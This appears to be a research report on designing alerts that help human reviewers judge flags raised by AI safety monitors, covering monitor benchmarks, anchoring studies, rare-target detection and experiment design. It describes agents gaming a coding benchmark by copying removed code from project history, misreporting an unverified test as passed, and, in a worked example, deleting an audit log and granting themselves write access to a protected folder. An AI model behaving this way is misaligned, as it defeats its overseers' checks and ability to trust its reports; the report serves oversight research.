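In 65 of the 71 cases, people did more to check the code than run the required checks. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They overlooked what the evidence meant in five cases, and in four others they recognized the defect but failed to fix it.

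The refund defect shows why general checks fail. A program that ignores refunds gives the right total when there are none, so someone could run many tests without refunds and become more confident with each one. One test with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect, because the total should be zero.

In 34 of the 43 cases where people failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asks reviewers to escalate only the cases they feel unsure about would miss most failures like these.

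One result suggests that alertness also fades quickly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect. This is weak evidence because the second figure comes from only six people. If it holds for safety reviewers, catching one real case would do little to keep them alert after the next false alarm.

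For the deleted log, a general check would confirm that the agent deleted some logs and that the disk now has free space. To find the problem, the reviewer has to compare the date of each deleted file with the 30-day limit. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight requirements that nobody has tested. Here, an alert could make the comparison for her.

### Whether a monitor can find the right step

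An alert can point to the decisive step only if the monitor finds it. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench, a set of tests for this. One part uses 100 coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had decided. The monitor sees only what happened before the objection and has to name the decision and cite the evidence for it. In one example, the agent's cleanup at the end of a session risked deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

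Eight models read the raw sessions and cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34–55% of cases, depending on the model. Grouping each record by what the user had asked for, what the agent did and how it responded raised the range to 37–61%. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so a monitor got no credit for citing a nearby step that might have served the reviewer just as well. For three of the models, the average on raw sessions fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest.

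The monitors also raised many false alarms. On a set of 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that didn't, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions with such a decision and 88% of those without, so its alarm was almost no evidence that a session contained one. GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions with such a decision and 36% of those without, and improved to 54% and 16% with the grouped record. These decisions are subtler than sabotage, and many were reasonable choices that a user would just want to know about.

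The other two parts of AgentMonBench use collections of code. In one, the researchers removed requirements from the task description, and the monitor had to notice choices in the code that the description no longer covered. In the other, they changed what the code did in ways that the existing tests didn't catch. Monitors often failed even with the grouped evidence. In 69% to 81% of these failures, the monitor had the relevant evidence but misread it or missed its importance, so supplying more evidence would not have been enough. Sun and colleagues tested only models, and a person might have judged the same material better or worse.

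### Comparing groups of traces

A monitor usually looks for kinds of misconduct that somebody has already thought of. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that instead shows a person what is unusual about one group of traces. It splits every trace into single actions, and a language model summarizes each one in general terms, such as "search for a function definition". The tool then places the actions on a map, with similar ones close together. For each point on the map, it calculates:

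difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

Red areas show where one group does something much more than the others. The reviewer clicks a few points there, reads the original commands, and decides whether anything is wrong.

The researchers used it to compare models on Commit0, a test in which an agent has to rewrite code removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 had a cluster of actions that read the project's history, which still contained the removed code. The model had been copying that code. After the test's maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models also lost points. A monitor could easily have missed this. Claude Opus 4.6 described a similar action from another test as "a routine investigation step" until the researchers told it what to look for.

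The researchers also measured how far down a list of actions ordered by Hodoscope the first clear case of misbehavior appeared. In three sets of traces, it was on average within the first four actions. In random order, it would have been about the 6th, 29th or 91st, depending on the set, so the tool reduced the number of actions a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23. The researchers used fixed rules to identify misbehavior, so these results apply to a reviewer who recognizes it on sight.

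Hodoscope probably wouldn't find the deleted audit log. A single deletion wouldn't form a cluster, and if every group of agents deleted audit logs, no group would stand out. An unusual action may also be harmless, such as a different way of debugging. The tool is better suited to finding patterns across thousands of traces, which a company could then have its monitor check for. For a single alert, the same comparison could add a line of context, such as "none of the other 300 cleanup runs this month deleted an audit log".

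### Connecting the summary to the trace

An alert's summary can be short if every statement links to the exact step it describes in the record. The link should open the command and its result, not the agent's comment on them. The person who believed the log about the shopping cart, for example, needed to see the screenshot of the cart. Most participants in the study by Kim and colleagues never opened a source, so the alert should show the most important evidence without a click.

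The alert should also show what the user asked for beside what the agent did. This comparison is the best feature of the specification display, but it shouldn't rely on the agent's own claims. If the instruction sets a limit of 30 days, an ordinary program can check the date of every deleted file against that limit more reliably than a language model or a tired person can. A requirement such as "don't disturb other users" needs judgment, so the alert should show the evidence without a green check.

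A "not checked" label is as useful for the task's requirements as for a missing fact about backups. Participants in the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues valued the specification partly because it showed what the agent had failed to find. Sun and colleagues give an example of the harm of leaving this out. A coding agent reported that its connection to an outside service had passed a test, but the test had reused a stored answer and never contacted the service. When the researchers gave the agent a review tool, it corrected its report to say that the live connection was unverified. An alert could label each requirement "met", "not met" or "not checked". If the monitor read only part of the trace, the alert should show which part.

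The full trace should be one click away and open at the flagged step, with the steps before and after it visible. The best monitors in AgentMonBench cited none of the expected evidence in about four cases out of ten, so an alert that contained only the steps the monitor selected would often leave the reviewer with the wrong ones. All 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin's last study used the text trace at some point when it was part of the display. In the previous study, which put the trace in a separate panel, only half the participants used it.

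### Two alerts for the deleted log

The following example alerts describe the same 40-step trace. Nobody has tested them on reviewers, and the first contains a deliberate mistake.

**Alert A**

> **Deletion of audit logs (suspicion: 87 of 100)**
>
> The agent deliberately deleted an audit log, in clear violation of its instructions. Audit logs record who did what on a system, and deleting them is a well-known way to hide earlier activity. The agent listed the folder's contents before the deletion, so it knew the log was only two days old. It then reported a successful cleanup without mentioning the log. This behavior is consistent with an attempt to conceal misconduct and warrants immediate escalation.

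**Alert B**

| | |
|---|---|
| **Instruction** (step 1, typed by the engineer) | "Delete the logs in /srv/build/logs that are older than 30 days." |
| **Command** (step 14) | `rm /srv/build/logs/*.log` |
| **Files affected** (dates from the server's records) | The agent deleted 41 files. Of these, 40 were older than 30 days. One, audit.log, was two days old. |
| **Possible innocent reading** | The pattern `*.log` matches every log in the folder. The agent's list of files showed names but no dates (step 12), so it may not have known that audit.log was recent. |
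| **Not checked** | Whether a backup exists. What audit.log recorded. No person has read steps 15 to 40. |
| **Open question** | Did the agent see the date of audit.log at any point before step 14? |
| **Full trace** | Opens at step 14 |

A reviewer who reads only Alert A learns that a recent audit log is gone and that the monitor rated this as serious, but not how the agent came to delete it. The alert's strongest sign of intent is its claim that the agent knew the file's age. That claim is wrong, because the list the agent saw contained no dates. The reviewer could discover this at step 12, but the alert doesn't cite that step, and its argument seems complete without it. She will probably report sabotage if she trusts the alert, and otherwise she has to search 40 steps for a reason to disagree.

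With Alert B, she can see within a minute that the agent went beyond its instructions for one file out of 41, and that it used a pattern instead of naming the audit log. Carelessness now looks more likely than concealment, though an agent that wanted to remove the audit log could use a broad pattern as cover. She can look for the date in the first 13 steps, which is a much smaller job than judging the agent's motives. If she finds no date, she can still report that the agent deleted files by age without checking their age.

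If the command had instead been `rm /srv/build/logs/audit.log`, Alert A's wording could stay the same, but Alert B would immediately show that the agent had specifically targeted the audit log.

Alert B has drawbacks. It takes longer to read, and somebody has to build the program that compares the dates. The reviewer could also dismiss a real attack after reading the innocent explanation, as arguments on both sides sometimes misled people in the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues. And without the score, she can't tell how urgent the monitor rated the case, although the company could still use the 87 to set the alert's place in her queue.

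The monitor missed step 24, where the agent gave itself permission to write to a protected folder, so neither alert mentions it. Alert A gives a seemingly complete account and instructions for what to do next, so the reviewer has little reason to keep reading. Alert B at least includes a note that no person has read the later steps. If she scrolls down ten steps and finds the permission change, she will have to reconsider whether the deletion was careless.

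## Deciding when the reviewer sees the monitor's opinion

Alert B left out the monitor's score and its accusation of concealment. The company could still show them to the reviewer after she has read the command and the instruction and written down what she thinks happened. The monitor's opinion could then change her mind, but it wouldn't determine what she looks for first.

### Four sequences

Most alerts show the monitor's **opinion first**. The reviewer reads "sabotage, 87 of 100" and then looks for a reason to disagree. This order takes the least time and effort, but it also gives a wrong opinion the most influence over the reviewer.

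With **evidence first**, the reviewer reads the instruction, the command and the file dates, and records a judgment before seeing the monitor's opinion. She has to think through every case, including the easy ones. She may also anchor on her own judgment and reject the monitor's verdict when it is correct.

An alert can also offer the monitor's **opinion on request**, behind a button. This saves time on cases the reviewer finds easy, but a reviewer who is confidently wrong won't press the button. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most people who missed a hidden defect were confident. A tired reviewer may press the button immediately, which has the same effect as showing the opinion first.

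The company could instead use **two reviewers**, only one of whom sees the monitor's opinion. The opinion can then anchor only one of them, and the company can discuss the cases on which they disagree. This doubles the reviewing time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a similar safeguard in Germany's breast screening program. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist. A second reader may help less than hoped, though. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites earlier work in which a person tended to miss the same rare targets as their partner.

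### Making people think before they accept advice

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual judgment and makes a person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

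In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
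| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI still did far better than people using these designs. The three designs did not differ significantly, but fewer than 50 people on average used each one, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Accuracy over all questions barely changed, which implies that forcing people to think lowered accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right, offsetting the gain when it was wrong.

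People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the AI was wrong, they also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that lets its reviewers choose the design they like most may get the one that lets the most errors through. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which is about AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can reduce performance.

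Buçinca and colleagues also checked who benefited by splitting participants by *need for cognition*, which is how much a person enjoys hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so whether the benefit was unequal depends on the measure. Only the half with higher need for cognition liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less.

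### AI as a first or second opinion

Professionals might respond differently from people recruited online. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion immediately, and eight saw it after recording their own.

The AI put a red triangle beside every finding it scored at 60% or higher. Radiologists who saw the triangles immediately reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those that scored just above. Part of this jump was probably not caused by the triangles, because radiologists who judged before seeing them also reported more of the findings just above 60% (40%, compared with 25% just below). The AI had almost no influence on findings that could threaten the animal's life.

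The radiologists who judged first then largely ignored the AI. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers, and only 5% of those where the AI disagreed with them. This protected them from the AI's mistakes but also lost them most of its help, since it was right 94% of the time and they were right 90%. *Impact of Data Presentation on Physician Performance* found a similar effect in breast ultrasound. Doctors departed less from their own assessment when the AI's advice followed it directly than when they read the case separately with the AI.

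Judging first did not take the veterinary radiologists longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. However, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* cites several chest imaging studies which found that readers were faster but performed slightly worse when the computer's marks were visible from the start than when they were added afterwards.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss diagnoses. Physicians scored 75% unaided, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. It was also about a minute faster per case, though this difference became significant only after the researchers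 excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions.

This result favors showing the opinion first, but GPT-4 alone scored at least as well as either group, so anchoring on its opinion would usually help. The trial did not report how physicians did when the AI was wrong. GPT-4 was told to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but in 48% of sampled cases its list contained all three diagnoses that the physician had just entered, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen a physician's answers. A safety monitor should therefore write its opinion before the reviewer records hers, and the system should not let the monitor revise that opinion afterwards.

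Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned trainee teachers in China to see an AI's recommendation before or after making their own judgment. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations contained a plausible mistake. When the recommendation was flawed, trainees who judged first got both the plan and the reason right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the recommendation first. When it was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, not a significant difference. The trainees also used the advice more than the radiologists had. When the recommendation was good, 19.5% of the judge-first group's answers changed from wrong to right.

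Three of these studies allow the same break-even calculation as in earlier sections. Here the threshold is the gain from withholding the opinion at first, divided by the gain plus the loss. The last column multiplies the loss by ten, for cases where a miss does ten times as much harm as a false escalation.

| Study | Gain when wrong | Loss when right | Withhold if advice is right less than | If misses are ten times as harmful |
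|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues (all forcing designs) | 19 points | about 5 points | 79% | 28% |
| Fogliato and colleagues (clearer findings only) | 4 points | 2 points | 67% | 17% |
| Yan | 16 points | 1 point | 94% | 62% |

Monitor B's precision of 37.5% is below every threshold in the fourth column. If misses are weighted tenfold, withholding the opinion is still better only on Yan's figures. The losses are small and uncertain, and the tasks are very different from reviewing agents, so the thresholds could easily be far off. But they suggest that showing the evidence first is a good default for a monitor with many false alarms, and that the most dangerous categories of alert need extra protection against misses. A second reviewer could provide it if either reviewer can escalate the case.

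### Highlighting evidence without delaying the verdict

Designers sometimes hope that giving people support before they decide will avoid the bias that comes from justifying a verdict afterwards. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, tested a tool built on this idea. The tool underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the official criteria for autism, and suggests a diagnosis above them.

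Twenty-one clinicians each judged two cases with the tool and two without. They were right in 66.7% of decisions without the tool, 62.5% of the 32 decisions where the tool's suggestion was correct, and 40.0% of the 10 where it was wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees got none of their four decisions right, while fully trained clinicians got four of six right. Only this difference was statistically significant, and it is based on ten decisions.

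In one case, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism. The tool wrongly suggested that the child didn't, and only two of the six clinicians who used it reached the right decision. Three of six did without the tool, so the sentence was easy to overlook anyway. The study didn't compare different orders of showing the evidence and the verdict, but it gives no reason to think that underlining the evidence protects people from a wrong verdict when both are on the screen from the start.

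### When real cases are rare

Even when the monitor's opinion appears at the right time, a reviewer can miss a real problem after weeks of false alarms. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, as *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* recounts. Researchers have since found this *low-prevalence effect* in searches for weapons in baggage, cancers in mammograms and hazards on roads, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

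It also affects experts at work. In breast screening, only three or four women in every thousand have cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary work over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013). Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 cases together.

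A meta-analysis of 29 publications, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), found that rarity makes people demand more evidence before they report a target, but doesn't reliably make them worse at telling targets from other things. Demanding some extra evidence is sensible, since a weak sign of sabotage is more likely to be a false alarm when sabotage is rare. But it is harmful if a miss does much more damage than a false escalation. Caruso and colleagues warn that their estimate may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger effects.

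Precision, the share of a monitor's alerts that are real, is the rate that matters for a reviewer. Only 0.9% of Monitor A's alerts are real, which is close to Wolfe's rarest condition, while 37.5% of Monitor B's are real, which is close to his most common one. If his results applied, reviewers would recognize about 70% of A's real alerts and about 90% of B's. They would still find more harm with A than with B, 63 cases against 54, if the company could pay for all the reading. The rarity of real alerts would not be enough to justify choosing B, the stricter monitor, though fatigue and limited time might be.

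Slowing people down doesn't seem to solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forced delays and pairs of searchers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

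### False threats at airports and seeded cases

Many countries require airports to use a related method called *threat image projection*. The system adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low have to retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports with the system detected more threats than those without it, and screeners found their work more engaging. Performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge the size of the benefit.

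A company could do the same with seeded cases, using them to keep reviewers alert as well as to measure their performance. Becker and colleagues tested this by having students search for a letter T among Ls. They mixed 50 extra images that had a known target into 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the extras, and the students found more of the rare targets in the ordinary images.

The benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the ones people needed to find. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every extra target was a T, detection of Ts improved most and detection of Os did not improve at all. In a version where one letter dominated the extra images, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that letter. A company that seeds its queue only with deleted logs may therefore train reviewers to look for deleted logs without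 helping them notice a permission change ten steps later. Seeded cases should cover many kinds of harm, though they can't cover attacks nobody has thought of.

Chen and Howe compared seeding with double reading. With seeding, each image had one reader instead of two, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. These raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more of the real targets but also seemed to raise more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they got better at telling images with a target from those without. In the first experiment, they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. Becker's students raised almost no extra false alarms, perhaps because a T is easy to recognize once someone looks at it. An ambiguous agent trace is probably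 more like Chen and Howe's blurry shapes.

The number of seeded cases depends on how common the company wants harm to appear. If a queue has *N* alerts, of which a share *p* are real, the number needed to raise the harmful share to *t* is:

seeded cases = N × (t − p) / (1 − t)

If a queue gets 50 alerts a week and 1% are real, adding 5 seeded cases raises that share to 10%. At ten minutes each, they add 50 minutes of review. If Wolfe's miss rates carried over, this would cut the miss rate from 30% to 16%. Raising the share to 50% would take 49 seeded cases, or about eight hours of review. Monitor A's 10,000 alerts would need about 1,020 seeded cases to reach 10%, which would add 170 hours. Monitor B's queue wouldn't need any for this purpose.

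Seeding could also damage trust. In the queue of 50, about one real case and ten seeded cases arrive every two weeks. A reviewer who finds convincing evidence of sabotage could reasonably assume it is another test and respond slowly. To prevent this, the system should tell her that a case was seeded as soon as she records her decision, before she alerts anyone else. If no message appears, she knows the case isn't a test. The company should also tell reviewers in advance that it seeds the queue. Chen and Howe told their participants about the seeding, and the participants still found more targets.

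### Feedback, warnings and training

Telling reviewers whether they were right can make the low-prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts toward answering "nothing there" in experiments that gave feedback after every case. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that a person was right to report nothing. Some experimenters have reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets. A company that did this would mislead its reviewers about their own work, and they would have good reason to distrust later feedback.

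Feedback on seeded cases avoids that problem because it is honest and mostly concerns real harm. Becker and colleagues found that extra targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made targets seem more common. Students who received feedback were more accurate, but their advantage was not clearly larger in the blocks with extra targets, so they may have been better at the task already. Feedback about the monitor's errors also has limits. Clinicians in Choudhury's study still accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations despite such feedback.

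General warnings have a poor record. Those in DeepMind's fact-checking interface didn't stop wrong fact-checks from misleading people. Training hasn't solved the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in how AI works, though they might have done worse without the training. Sánchez also reports that training aimed only at correcting biases has had inconsistent results, partly because doctors' errors come from gaps in knowledge about as often as from bias.

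Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which steps that forced doctors to think carefully at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. Worked examples of real sabotage and harmless look-alikes may therefore help a safety reviewer more than a lecture on automation bias. A company could combine practice and teaching by using seeded cases as short lessons and explaining the decisive step after each one.

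### Matching the sequence to the time available

When an agent is waiting for approval, the reviewer may have only seconds before the delay becomes a nuisance, while a review after the fact can take hours. The choices below are inferences from the experiments above, because none of those experiments tested these sequences on people reviewing AI agents.

| Time available | Example | Sequence | Reason |
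|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An agent asks to install a software package | Opinion immediately, beside the command and the user's instruction | There is no time to record a separate judgment. If nobody could undo the action, the system should hold it and give the reviewer minutes |
| Minutes | The system has paused an agent that gave itself new permissions | Evidence, a one-click judgment, then the opinion | The pause limits further harm, and a brief commitment costs little time |
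| Hours, minor harm possible | A nightly cleanup script sets off a familiar alert | Evidence, with the opinion on request | The reviewer can close easy cases quickly, and a mistake costs little |
| Hours, serious harm possible | An agent has deleted a recent audit log | Evidence, a written judgment that names the decisive step, then the opinion | Many alerts are false, and the opinion can still point out something she missed |
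| Hours, catastrophic harm possible | An agent may have sabotaged safety research | Two reviewers, one without the opinion, either of whom can escalate | A missed case would cost far more than a second person's time |

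## Testing whether the alert improves decisions

Nobody has tried the sequences in the last section, or the two example alerts for the deleted log, on people who review AI agents. A company that wants to know which design leads to better decisions will probably have to run its own experiment. It can't just ask reviewers which design they like. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies and argues that people's ratings of their trust in an AI don't show whether they follow it at the right times.

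### Setting up the comparison

Suppose the company wants to compare Alert A, which gives a verdict, a score and a written accusation, with Alert B, which gives the instruction, the command and the file dates. The experiment could have five steps:

1. Draw cases from the real queue of flagged traces.
2. Ask people who haven't seen the monitor's opinion to settle what happened in each case, with the full trace and plenty of time.
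3. Add cases where the monitor is wrong, including both false alarms and missed harm.
4. Assign reviewers at random to Alert A, Alert B or no help, which means the trace and the question but nothing from the monitor.
5. Record each reviewer's decision, her reason, the time she spends and her confidence.

A purely random sample in the first step would contain too few real cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an example in which 950 of every 1,000 items are routine, 30 are borderline and 20 are defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Testing 40 of each type avoids this problem, but the company then has to weight the results by how common each type is in real work.

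The second step has to be independent of the monitor and of past reviews. If the company treated the monitor's verdict as the right answer, the experiment would favor whichever alert made reviewers agree with the monitor. Some cases will have no clear answer even after hours of study, and the company should leave those out of the accuracy score.

Missed harm is the hardest test material to find because the monitor never flagged it. Experimenters can plant it in a trace that the monitor flags for another reason, like the permission change in the deleted-log case. They should then count separately how often reviewers find it.

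Without the no-help group, the company could learn that Alert B is better than Alert A, but not whether either is better than no help. It also couldn't measure over-reliance, because that requires a comparison with unaided work. All three groups should have the same time per case as reviewers have in the real queue.

Asking reviewers for their reasons can reveal lucky guesses. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, security analysts often made the right decision but gave the wrong reason. Reasons are easy to score when reviewers give the number of the step that decided their answer. Confidence ratings show whether a design makes reviewers more confident in their wrong decisions.

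The participants should also resemble the people who will do the job. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 studies used novices. A company could repeat the test after a few months, because DeepMind's fact-checkers improved so much with practice that the AI's evidence stopped helping them.

### When the average hides the difference

Suppose the monitor is right in half of the test cases and both alerts lead to 70% correct decisions. They could still work very differently, as in these invented results:

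| | Correct when the monitor is right | Correct when it is wrong | Overall, if 37.5% of alerts are real | Overall, if 80% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 90% | 50% | 65% | 82% |
| Alert B | 75% | 65% | 69% | 73% |

Alert B would be better for Monitor B's queue, while Alert A would be better for a much more precise monitor. The company can see this only if it reports results for the two kinds of case separately.

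In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised appropriate reliance, meaning following good advice and rejecting bad, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations seem to have made people somewhat more likely to follow any advice, right or wrong.

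Researchers often use two measures from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) to see which people changed their minds and whether they were right to. Each person decides alone, sees the advice, and decides again.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right:

RAIR = cases where she switched to the right answer / all such cases

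**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** covers cases where she was right at first and the advice was wrong:

RSR = cases where she kept her right answer / all such cases

Suppose a reviewer judges 100 real alerts and 100 false ones. She first dismisses 40 of the real alerts, then escalates 24 of those after reading the monitor's opinion, so her RAIR is 60%. She also first dismisses 70 of the false alerts, but dismisses only 49 of them after reading the opinion, so her RSR is 70%. Reading the opinion led her to correct 24 mistakes and make 21 new ones.

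Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, using AI advice that was wrong half the time. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a result of borderline statistical significance, while RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, so the same explanation could look good or bad if a designer reported only one measure.

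A formula in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines the measures. If *h* is the person's accuracy alone and *a* is the share of advice that is right, the formula implies that advice changes her accuracy by:

(1 − h) × a × RAIR − h × (1 − a) × (1 − RSR)

This assumes that her chance of being right on her own is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. With Schemmer's figures, an *h* of 55% and Monitor B's precision of 37.5%, advice would lower accuracy by about 5 points without highlighting and 4 points with it, so she would do best with no advice.

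RAIR and RSR require reviewers to make a judgment before they see the AI's advice. Committing to a judgment changes how people use advice, as it did with the veterinary radiologists who then largely ignored the AI. These measures therefore suit alerts that show evidence first. For an alert that opens with the verdict, the company should compare reviewers who see the alert with a separate group who don't. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 required a first judgment, so much of the published evidence may not apply to alerts like Alert A.

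### Readier to say "harmful", but no more discerning

A display can lead reviewers to catch more real cases just by making them say "harmful" more often. Signal detection theory separates this effect from better judgment. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to assess people who oversee AI.

The theory assumes that every case gives the reviewer some feeling of suspicion, which is stronger on average for harmful cases but varies. She says "harmful" when the feeling passes a cutoff. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of harmful cases she calls harmful, and the *false-alarm rate*, F, is the share of harmless cases she calls harmful. Two numbers follow from these rates:

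d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −0.84 for 20%. The *sensitivity*, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells harmful cases from harmless ones, and it is 0 when she does no better than guessing. The *criterion*, c, measures how much suspicion she needs before she says "harmful". It is 0 when she favors neither answer and negative when she leans toward "harmful".

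| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First display | 80% | 20% | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0 |
| Second display | 95% | 45% | 1.64 + 0.13 = 1.77 | −0.76 |

d′ is almost the same for both displays, so the second hardly helps reviewers tell harmful cases from harmless ones. Counting only hits would make it look much better. If the company told reviewers using the first display to escalate more readily, until they caught 95% of harmful cases, they would wrongly escalate about 48% of harmless ones. With the second display, the figure is 45%.

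A lower criterion may still be worth having. Monitor B's 160 alerts contain 60 real cases and 100 false ones. With the first display, reviewers would miss 12 real cases and wrongly escalate 20 harmless ones. With the second, they would miss 3 and wrongly escalate 45. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false escalation, the second result is better. But the company could get most of that benefit by telling reviewers to escalate on weaker evidence, and an instruction is easier to adjust than a bias that reviewers don't know they have.

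*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The groups that received its recommendations needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI (their criterion, the threshold for saying yes, was 0.19 to 0.34 lower). They did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′, which measures how well people can tell whether the theme is present. A group that could explore the evidence without a recommendation had about the same criterion as people without AI, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for the group that got only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it, but their criterion was no different.

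Both formulas fail if a reviewer catches every harmful case or raises no false alarms, because Z is infinite at 0% and 100%. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tested whether people could spot AI teammates, corrected for this by adding half a case to the count and one case to the total. Ten hits out of ten become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. With so few cases, one different answer can still change d′ a lot, so the company should give more weight to a group's results than to one reviewer's.

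### How many judgments the test needs

DeepMind's fact-checkers were right about 62% of the time without help on sentences the AI had got wrong. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new alert would lower a similar figure to 52%. The number of judgments it needs in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.62 and p₂ is 0.52. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Each group therefore needs about 380 independent judgments on cases where the monitor is wrong. If those cases make up half of the test, each group needs about 760 judgments in total. Detecting a fall of 5 points would take about four times as many judgments, and detecting a fall of 20 points would take about 94 per group on cases where the monitor is wrong.

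Judgments by the same person aren't independent, because a careless reviewer tends to be careless on many cases. To allow for this, the company can multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of relevant cases each person judges and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's results. With 20 cases each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Each group then needs about 740 relevant judgments from 37 reviewers, and an experiment with three groups needs 111 people.

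Few companies have that many safety reviewers. They can manage with fewer if each reviewer uses every design, on different cases and in random order, so that differences between people largely cancel out. They can also test only for large effects, which take fewer reviewers to detect. The test still needs many traces, because even a thousand judgments of the same five traces would provide little evidence about how the designs perform on others.

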